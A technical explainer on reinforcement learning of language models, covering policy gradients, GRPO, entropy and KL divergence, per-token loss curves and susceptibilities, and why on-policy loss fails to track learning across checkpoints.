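# Per-sample training signals under on-policy reinforcement learning: why changing data breaks them and what fixed evaluation can restore

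## Reinforcement learning of language models, and comparing checkpoints

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting the system so that actions with good scores become more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, a much longer phase in which the model learns to predict existing text. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning.

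To study how such abilities develop, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different points during training. The comparison is straightforward in pretraining because every checkpoint can process the same text. In reinforcement learning, however, the model learns from text it writes itself, and that text changes as the model does.

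### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a text of three tokens it is

$$p_\theta(x_1, x_2, x_3) = p_\theta(x_1)\; p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; p_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2),$$

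where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Training needs a number to push down, and the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, its loss there is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. At 0.25 the loss is 1.39, at 0.8 it is 0.22, and at 1 it would be zero. A text made of those three tokens has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.1$ and a total loss of 2.30, which is $-\ln 0.1$.

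Pretraining lowers the average of this loss over a very large body of text, which stays the same whatever the model does. If two checkpoints give different losses on the same token in the same context, the difference must come from their parameters.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are tokens. After "The capital of France is", a policy might give a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon".

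In each round of training, the program draws prompts from a dataset. The policy writes a response by sampling one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A prompt and one response make a rollout, so 16 prompts with 64 responses each give 1,024 rollouts. Each response then receives a score, and the program changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round uses the changed policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that this is far from the classical setting of an agent in a game, because the response usually doesn't affect which prompt comes next and a single score covers the whole response, however long it is. Agents that call tools over many turns are closer to the classical setting.

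The score can come from an automatic checker or from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the checkers that can replace the reward model, and uses a formal-verification toolchain. Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it.

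### The policy-gradient update

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward. For one prompt $x$, with responses $y$, policy $\pi_\theta$ and reward $R(x,y)$, it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

A checker that returns 0 or 1 has no useful slope, so there is nothing to differentiate in $R$. The parameters enter through the probabilities instead. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \ln \pi$, the gradient of the sum turns into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

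$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

This is convenient, because the training program can estimate an average by sampling. The logarithm of a response's probability is also a sum over its tokens, and those are numbers the model already computes. The simplest algorithm built on the identity, REINFORCE, samples a response and takes the step

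$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $y_{<t}$ stands for the response's earlier tokens and $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average reward. The difference $R - b$ is an advantage: how much better the response did than the baseline.

For example, suppose a question has only two possible answers, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the right one to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with $p$ starting at 0.2. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.8$ for the right answer and $-p = -0.2$ for the wrong one. With no baseline, the step is 0.8 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.16. With a baseline of 0.2, the step is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for the right answer and $(-0.2) \times (-0.2) = 0.04$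 for the wrong one, which also averages 0.16. The baseline does not change the expected step, but it reduces the variance from 0.102 to 0.058. An average step with $\alpha = 1$ moves $p$ from 0.2 to about 0.227.

Later algorithms keep this structure and differ mostly in how they compute the advantage and how they limit the size of each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward still to come and uses the prediction as its baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes this second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question from the policy, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the first is 0.75 above the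 average and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and, when only the final outcome is scored, uses the result as the advantage for every token of the response.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares training methods. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both move the parameters along $\nabla \ln \pi$, the direction that makes a given token more probable. In supervised training, the tokens come from a dataset chosen beforehand, and each has weight 1. In GRPO, they come from the policy, and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative. A token's loss can therefore rise between checkpoints because reinforcement learning pushed it up.

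### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy being trained or measured, and off-policy otherwise. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make the distinction exact by storing each rollout with the parameters that generated it. Every entry in an on-policy dataset then has the parameters of the policy in question, while an off-policy dataset can mix rollouts from many points in training.

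Suppose a program collects 1,024 rollouts and makes four updates, each using the whole batch. The first update uses on-policy data. By the fourth, the parameters have changed three times, so the rollouts are slightly off-policy. Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as common practice, and notes that most of these algorithms are derived as on-policy methods but used slightly off-policy. He also warns that people who tune models on human preferences use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from an earlier version of the same model. Comparing checkpoints requires the strict sense, in which a response sampled from checkpoint 300 is on-policy for checkpoint 300 but off-policy for checkpoint 400.

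Developers accept training data that changes during a run because fresh samples train better. *DeepSeekMath* reports a direct test in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from its own correct answers, generated either entirely by the starting model or continually by the current policy. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh answers later did clearly better. The paper gives the plausible explanation that the policy's responses hardly differ from the starting model's at first and then drift away from them. This drift also makes checkpoints hard to compare.

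### Entropy and KL divergence

Two numbers appear in almost every log of a reinforcement-learning run. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) \ln \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}),$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 choice has 0.33. Training tends to lower it, because rewarding the responses that won concentrates probability on them, and a policy that samples fewer alternatives finds fewer new winners. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a search agent, the first version's entropy slid from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. For scale, a choice between two tokens has those entropies when the favourite has a probability of roughly 95% and 99%.

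The formula gives the entropy at one position, given one context. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the metric describes the policy's uncertainty "on the current training distribution". When the contexts are the policy's own partial responses, a fall in average entropy can mean that the policy has become more certain in the same contexts, or that it more often reaches contexts where it was already certain.

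The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

If $P$ gives 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens and $Q$ gives 0.5 to each, the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37$. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in this example gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In reinforcement learning, $P$ is usually the current policy and $Q$ the reference model, and the KL penalty is proportional to the divergence.

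### Why compare checkpoints sample by sample

Plotting one average over training, such as the loss on a large test set, hides when individual tokens are learned. For example, 100 tokens might each have a loss that stays at 3 until some checkpoint, then drops to 0.5 and stays there. If one token drops at each of 100 checkpoints, the average falls by 0.025 each time. The plot is a straight line, even though every token was learned in a jump.

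Something close to this happens in real pretraining. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. The average loss followed a smooth power law, but the loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off at a lower value. The loss on a given token also dropped at about the same time in independent runs with different random seeds, which is evidence against noise as the explanation.

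Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such moments are frequent and that averaging over all data hides most of them. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, and the groups matched the positions of the digits. The skill of carrying a digit appeared only when they also split each example's loss change by direction in parameter space. Even a single sample's loss curve can therefore combine several things that the model learned at different times.

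Theory and a small experiment suggest that similar steps occur in reinforcement learning. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed theoretically how transformers, the standard language-model architecture, learn multi-step reasoning from rewards on the final outcome alone. Easier problems become learnable first, and learning them makes harder ones learnable. Progress is steady if difficulty rises gradually, but jumps in difficulty cause long plateaus that end in sudden transitions. Elliott and colleagues observed stages in an actual run, with a small agent that searches a grid for cheese. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed deterministically for the top-left region, where the cheese often lay, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The shortfall from the best possible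 return fell sharply at each transition. One aggregate number was enough to reveal the stages in such a small environment, but stages could blur together much more easily in a language model that trains on thousands of unrelated prompts.

Pretraining can be studied sample by sample, with loss curves for single tokens or with susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the model responds when one kind of data gets slightly more weight. These methods are hard to carry over to reinforcement learning because the samples change during training. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* warns that the "loss" in a policy-gradient program is not a loss in the usual sense, partly because its data must come from the most recent policy. The average reward can also mislead. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained coding agents and found that the mean reward of the rollouts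 stayed flat while the validation curves showed learning. Every step drew different tasks, so the mean reflected which tasks were in the batch.

Between checkpoints, the policy samples different responses, the reward for a given response may change, and the effect of the KL penalty varies with how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If each checkpoint is measured on its own samples, it is unclear what a change in the measurement means.

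## Per-token loss curves and susceptibilities, and what they hold fixed

Studies of pretraining avoid this ambiguity by measuring every checkpoint on the same text. The measurements form a matrix. Each row is a fixed pair of a context $x_i$ and the token $y_i$ that follows it, each column is a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_t$, and the entry is the loss on that token:

$$\ell_i(t) = -\ln p_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

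A per-token loss curve is one row of this matrix, plotted from left to right. Three invented rows could look like this:

| Context and next token | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for i in range" → "(" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "The capital of France is" → "Paris" | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "17 + 25 =" → "42" | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

The same word in two contexts makes two rows, since the model may learn to predict it in one context long before the other.

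### The quantization model

An influential early use of such rows came from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. Suppose that a fraction $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens depends on the $k$-th quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ quanta the average loss is then approximately

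$$L_n \approx a + c\, n^{-\alpha},$$

with $c$ a constant. This is a smooth power law, even though each token's loss falls in a single jump.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by recording the loss on about 10 million tokens for several Pythia models, an open series whose members differ mainly in size. The columns of their matrix were therefore mostly model sizes, not checkpoints. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but more typically it improved at several. This is consistent with the theory only if most tokens depend on more than one quantum.

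They also grouped tokens by the skill needed to predict them. They computed the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the parameters and clustered tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, because predictions that use the same internal mechanism should depend on the same parameters. They sorted 10,000 tokens that the smallest model already predicted well into 400 clusters. In most clusters the predicted token was always the same, usually for a coherent reason, but a few clusters were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence.

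This evidence is only suggestive. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The clustering also treated each token as depending on one quantum, though the loss curves suggested otherwise. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and noted that without repeated runs, some sharp drops in loss could be noise.

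Controlled experiments have since shown that the mechanism can work. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 artificial tasks of different frequencies. Each task's loss fell abruptly at its own time, while the weighted average fell over an interval 22.6 times as wide as the median task's drop. When a task required two computations, its loss could fall in two steps with a plateau between them.

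The quanta of a real language model are harder to identify. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have to find quanta after the fact, and that the results often match no recognisable skill. They instead wrote 91 simple tasks in advance and tested them on checkpoints of nine models. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement did not hold when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score.

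### Fitting a sigmoid to each token

Wang and colleagues, who found stepwise learning beneath a smooth average loss, turned the shape of each row into a few numbers. They fitted the curve

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i (t - \tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the final plateau, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness, and $\tau_i$ is its midpoint, which is called the token's learning time. For example, if a token's loss falls from 3.0 to 0.5 with $\tau = 10{,}000$ steps and $\lambda = 0.002$ per step, the fitted loss is 2.70 at step 9,000, 1.75 at step 10,000 and 0.80 at step 11,000. The drop goes from 10% to 90% complete in about 2,200 steps, however long the run lasts.

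The fixed validation set came from the same mixture as the training data, which included Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The fit allowed a negative $\Delta_i$, so it could also describe forgotten tokens. The published loss matrix has a million rows. Tokens from books and general web text had the earliest average learning times, and code had the latest. Frequent tokens were learned before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context were learned before those that needed a long one.

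These learning times account for most of the shape of the average loss curve. Wang and colleagues replaced every token's drop in loss with one shared template, centred it on the token's learning time, and added up the results. The sum closely matched the measured rate at which the average loss fell, across more than 110 runs that also varied the amount of data and the size of the model. The learning times had some predictive value. When the team gave more weight to training samples with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

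A sigmoid has only one transition, so the fit turns a loss that falls in two steps into a single drop, and a good fit does not show that the token depends on a single skill. Wang and colleagues present the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main event from noisy data, not as an exact law. They report that the drops of different tokens are similar, but this similarity comes partly from the fit, because all sigmoids have the same shape once height and width are adjusted. The method also needs many saved checkpoints, and the main study of training steps took 133 GPU-days.

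A loss curve also doesn't show which part of the network changed. One attention head could take over another's function while the loss on a token stayed the same.

### How susceptibilities work

A susceptibility measures how the behaviour of one component of a trained network would respond if a given sample became slightly more common in the data. The component might be an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak external field. Here the network corresponds to the material, and the small change in the data corresponds to the field.

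The definition starts from a checkpoint $\theta^*$ and a probability distribution over the parameter settings around it, called the local posterior:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

$L(\theta)$ is the average loss over the data distribution $q$. The constant $n\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution over parameters favours low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly it concentrates around the checkpoint. Each sample from this distribution is a slightly altered copy of the model.

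Next, the definition needs a number that describes a component $C$. Baker and colleagues keep every parameter outside $C$ at its trained value, let the parameters inside $C$ vary, and record how far the average loss rises:

$$\phi_C(\theta) = L(\theta) - L(\theta^*), \qquad \text{with only the parameters in } C \text{ free}.$$

If $\phi_C$ is small across the cloud, the component can change a good deal without harming the model.

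Giving a sample $(x,y)$ a small extra weight $h$ changes the data distribution from $q$ to $(1-h)q + h\,\delta_{(x,y)}$, where $\delta_{(x,y)}$ puts all its weight on that pair. The average loss becomes $(1-h)L + h\,\ell_{xy}$, so its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\ell_{xy} - L$. Changing the loss changes the cloud, which slightly changes the average of $\phi_C$ over it. The susceptibility is the derivative of that average with respect to $h$ at $h=0$, divided by $n\beta$.

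Taken literally, this would require sampling a new cloud for every token. A short calculation avoids that. To first order in $h$, the extra weight multiplies the probability of each setting by $1 - n\beta h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. After renormalising, the average of $\phi_C$ moves by $-n\beta h$ times a covariance, which gives

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big].$$

The covariance uses only the original cloud. One set of draws therefore serves every token, and nobody has to retrain the model.

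Suppose the cloud for one attention head contains just four settings, all equally likely:

| Setting | Rise in average loss | Rise in the token's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The covariance between the rise in average loss and the difference is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. Direct reweighting confirms this. With $n\beta = 30$ and $h = 0.01$, the average rise in loss goes from 0.1500 to 0.1425, and dividing the change by $n\beta h = 0.3$ gives −0.025.

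A negative value means that damage to this head hurts the prediction of the token more than that of the average token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that changes to the head that harm the model overall tend to make the token relatively more probable, so the head normally works against that continuation. In practice, they first subtract each head's average over tokens, so the signs are relative to the other tokens in the analysis.

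### Sampling, and the local learning coefficient

A real network has far too many parameters for anyone to list its cloud. Researchers draw from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added random noise:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(\theta_s) + \gamma(\theta_s - \theta^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_s.$$

The loss gradient moves the parameters toward lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the Gaussian noise $\xi_s$ keeps them moving. The full loss is estimated from a small random batch of data. For per-token susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws for each head. They name sampling quality as their main limitation, because successive draws are correlated and the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. Sampling is also expensive,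 at about \$5,000 for all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at a single checkpoint.

The same draws give an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how tightly the data constrain a solution. If $\lambda$ is the LLC, the volume of nearby settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. With two parameters and the loss $u^2+v^2$, both directions matter and $\lambda = 1$. With the loss $(u+v)^2$, any change in $u$ can be cancelled by $v$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. The usual estimate is

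$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\big(\langle L\rangle - L(\theta^*)\big),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the cloud. If only the parameters of $C$ vary, this is $n\beta$ times the average of $\phi_C$. A susceptibility can therefore be read as the rate at which a component's LLC changes when a sample gains weight.

### What the components and clusters correspond to

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. They computed a susceptibility for each head on a large sample of tokens and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The leading direction was much the same for all heads and mostly separated word endings from word beginnings. The second direction picked out the induction circuit, a group of five heads that continues repeated text, for example by predicting "cat"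 after "the cat … the". In both layers, the heads in this circuit had the opposite sign from the rest. Four independently trained models gave the same result.

That is good evidence that the signal reflects the model's internal organisation. But the second direction explained only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other. Earlier work had already located the circuit by removing heads, and someone without that knowledge might have overlooked this direction.

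In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 context-and-token pairs in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters of pairs that lay close to one another and far from the rest. Some clusters correspond to grammar, such as prepositions or the first words of sentences, and others to mathematical notation, program code or web-page markup. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for emphasis, while the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. The clusters therefore reflect a token's role at least partly independently of its identity.

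About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many rarely active features. The comparison used a larger Pythia model, so a perfect match was unlikely. The clusters also stayed fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models' susceptibilities from scratch gave only 241 to 358 groups. Larger models presumably represent at least as many patterns, and the paper offers poorer sampling in more dimensions as one possible explanation for the lower count.

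A stronger test is to change the training data and see whether the predicted structure changes. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) does this by choosing a shift in structure and calculating the change in data that should produce it. If $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the sample weights shifts the component averages by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, up to a constant. The smallest change in the weights that produces a desired shift $d\mu$ is then $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$, where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to non-square matrices.

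Retraining the 3-million-parameter model with a weight of 0 on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner, and a weight of 4 often produced three induction heads, whereas ordinary training usually produced one.

A second experiment, on classifying strings of brackets, gave less tidy results. Models could fit the training data equally well by checking that the brackets nest properly or by only counting them. Adding samples that susceptibilities had identified as hard for the nesting rule led all 100 retrained models to count. Adding samples chosen to make counting harder shifted models towards nesting, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected the LLC of the counting solution to rise. They suggest that adding a whole class of samples changed the data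 too much for susceptibilities, which are a first-order approximation and describe only small changes.

### Four premises

Comparing these measurements across checkpoints relies on up to four premises:

1. **Same sample.** The context and the token are identical at every checkpoint.
2. **Same distribution.** The data against which the sample is weighed are the same.
3. **Same loss.** The same function scores the model at every checkpoint.
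4. **Near a minimum.** The checkpoint lies close to a minimum of that loss.

| Measurement | Same sample | Same distribution | Same loss | Near a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve of one token | needed | – | needed | – |
| Spread of learning times over a validation set | needed | needed | needed | – |
| LLC | – | needed | needed | needed |
| Susceptibility | needed | needed | needed | needed |

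A single token's loss curve requires the least to be held fixed, because the loss on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" does not depend on any other text. The distribution of text matters when researchers count how many tokens the model learns at each stage, since a validation set with more code would contain more tokens that the model learns late.

For susceptibilities, the data distribution enters the formula in three places: it shapes the cloud, it determines how much a change to the component costs, and it supplies the average loss that the formula subtracts from the token's loss. In the four-setting example, suppose that a new data distribution relies more heavily on the head, so that the average loss rises by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The token's own losses are unchanged. The difference is now zero in every row, and so the susceptibility goes from −0.025 to 0, although neither the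 network nor its prediction of the token has changed. (A new distribution would normally alter the probabilities of the four settings as well; the example keeps them equal for simplicity.)

Pretraining satisfies the first three premises almost automatically. Researchers can store the samples and the reference data, and they can use the same loss, the negative log-probability, to train the model, define the cloud and score the sample. Susceptibilities for reinforcement-learning agents need a different loss, built from the agent's returns.

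The premise about minima is only approximately true even in pretraining. Baker and colleagues define the local posterior around a local minimum, but they also computed susceptibilities throughout training, including at step 0, when the parameters are random. If the loss slopes downhill from a checkpoint, the draws can drift to parameters with lower loss. For example, if the loss is 2.00 at the checkpoint and averages 1.95 over the draws, then with $n\beta = 30$ the estimated LLC is −1.5, but a count of constrained directions can't be negative.

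One remedy is to choose a loss that the checkpoint minimizes by construction. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the altered model, which is zero at the checkpoint and never negative. However, this loss measures how far the predictions move, not whether they get better or worse, and each checkpoint has its own version of it.

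Ji and colleagues also found that the cloud may not be local. In Pythia-1B, SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull towards the checkpoint enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only that pull and not the loss. They tested only LLC estimates on a single bracket-matching task, so their results don't overturn the clusters found in smaller models, but they do make it less certain that a susceptibility in a large model describes the immediate surroundings of the checkpoint.

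## On-policy sampling: why loss on fresh responses does not track learning

Two of these premises, the same sample and the same distribution, fail when researchers score each checkpoint on responses it has just written. This measurement is tempting because the training program already computes the log-probability of every sampled token, so logging an average at each step takes almost no extra compute. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a study of how agents explore during reinforcement learning, plots a quantity of this kind called "training entropy", the policy's average entropy over the tokens of the newest batch.

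Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at checkpoint $t$. Its loss on fixed data from a distribution $q$, and its loss on its own fresh responses, are

$$L_{\text{fixed}}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\ln \pi_t(y \mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{on}}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[-\ln \pi_t(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the first formula, only the model doing the scoring depends on $t$. In the second, the responses depend on $t$ as well.

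### On-policy loss equals entropy

Writing the second expectation as a sum gives

$$L_{\text{on}}(t) = -\sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x) \ln \pi_t(y \mid x),$$

which is the entropy of the policy over whole responses. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, this entropy is also the expected sum of the next-token entropies at the positions the policy reaches.

The formula for on-policy loss does not include the reward. A policy that gives 90% to the right answer and 10% to a wrong one has the same loss as a policy with those two probabilities swapped. A falling loss curve therefore means that the policy has become more certain about what it writes. Finding out whether it is right more often requires checking the answers.

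The identity is exact only when the samples come from the policy's full distribution and the loss is the total for each response. Many programs cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which makes the average loss on the samples lower than the entropy. Dividing each response's loss by its length before averaging can also make the result differ from the average token entropy, because the length depends on which tokens the policy sampled.

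### The expected gradient is zero

A related fact concerns the gradient. OpenAI calls it the expected grad-log-prob lemma, and the proof takes one line. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

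If the earlier policy with one parameter and two answers gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for that answer and −0.9 for the other. The average gradient over the policy's samples is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0$. Because this average is zero, subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Training the policy to make all its own samples more probable, with equal weight, also produces no update on average, so the direction of the expected update comes from differences in reward.

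The lemma has a less obvious consequence for the on-policy loss. By the product rule, the gradient of the entropy has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta H = -\sum_y \big(\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big) \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first term is the change in loss from the policy sampling different responses. The second is the change from the model scoring a fixed set of responses differently, which is zero by the lemma. So for a very small update, the on-policy loss changes only because the data change.

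The "loss" that a policy-gradient program minimises is a different quantity because it multiplies each log-probability by a return or an advantage, but it tracks progress no better. OpenAI warns that after the first gradient step on a batch, this loss has no further connection to performance. Further steps on that batch can drive it towards minus infinity, but they will usually make the policy much worse.

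### A policy with two actions

Suppose a policy chooses between A and B, and training raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Measurement | Before (A at 0.5) | After (A at 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on fresh samples | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Loss on A | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| Loss on B | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| Mean loss on the old data, half A and half B | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The loss on fresh samples falls by 0.368, while the mean loss on the old data rises by 0.511. Neither number depends on which action is right. Accuracy rose from 50% to 90% if A is right, but fell to 10% if B is right. The two rows for fixed actions show which action the policy now prefers, so anyone who knows the right action can tell from them whether accuracy rose or fell. The on-policy average doesn't show which action the policy prefers, because it would also be 0.325 if the probability of B had risen to 0.9 instead.

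How much of the fall of 0.368 we attribute to the change in the model and how much to the change in the data depends on which we switch first. If we switch to the new model while keeping the old data, the loss rises by 0.511, and switching the data then lowers it by 0.879. If we instead switch first to the new data, with 90% A, the loss stays the same because the old model gives A and B the same loss. Switching the model then lowers the loss by 0.368.

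| Order | Part due to the model | Part due to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, on old data | +0.511 | −0.879 | −0.368 |
| Data first, then model | −0.368 | 0 | −0.368 |

The two orders give the model's part opposite signs whenever the policy changes. On the old data, the model's part is the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, which is never negative. On the new data, it is minus the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, which is never positive. The sign therefore depends on the choice of data, whatever the policy has learned. The exact zero for the data's part, by contrast, comes from starting at 0.5.

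Averaging the two orders gives +0.071 for the model and −0.439 for the data. Weighting the orders equally is a convention for dividing up the total, because the split depends on the order and there is no basis in the training run for preferring either one.

### Why the rows disappear

Long responses almost never come up twice, unlike samples from a policy with only two actions. If a policy has an average entropy of $h$ per token, a typical response of $T$ tokens has a probability of very roughly $e^{-hT}$. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured an entropy of 0.366 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning. By this estimate, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-159}$. One of their training runs ended at an entropy of 0.018,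 which still gives a probability of only about one in 60 million for a response of that length.

If every checkpoint generates its own responses, each column of the per-token loss matrix has mostly its own rows, so hardly any losses can be compared across checkpoints. The start of a response is a partial exception. The first token's context is just the prompt, and common openings recur, so a few rows have entries from more than one checkpoint. Once two responses differ by a single token, every later token has a different context.

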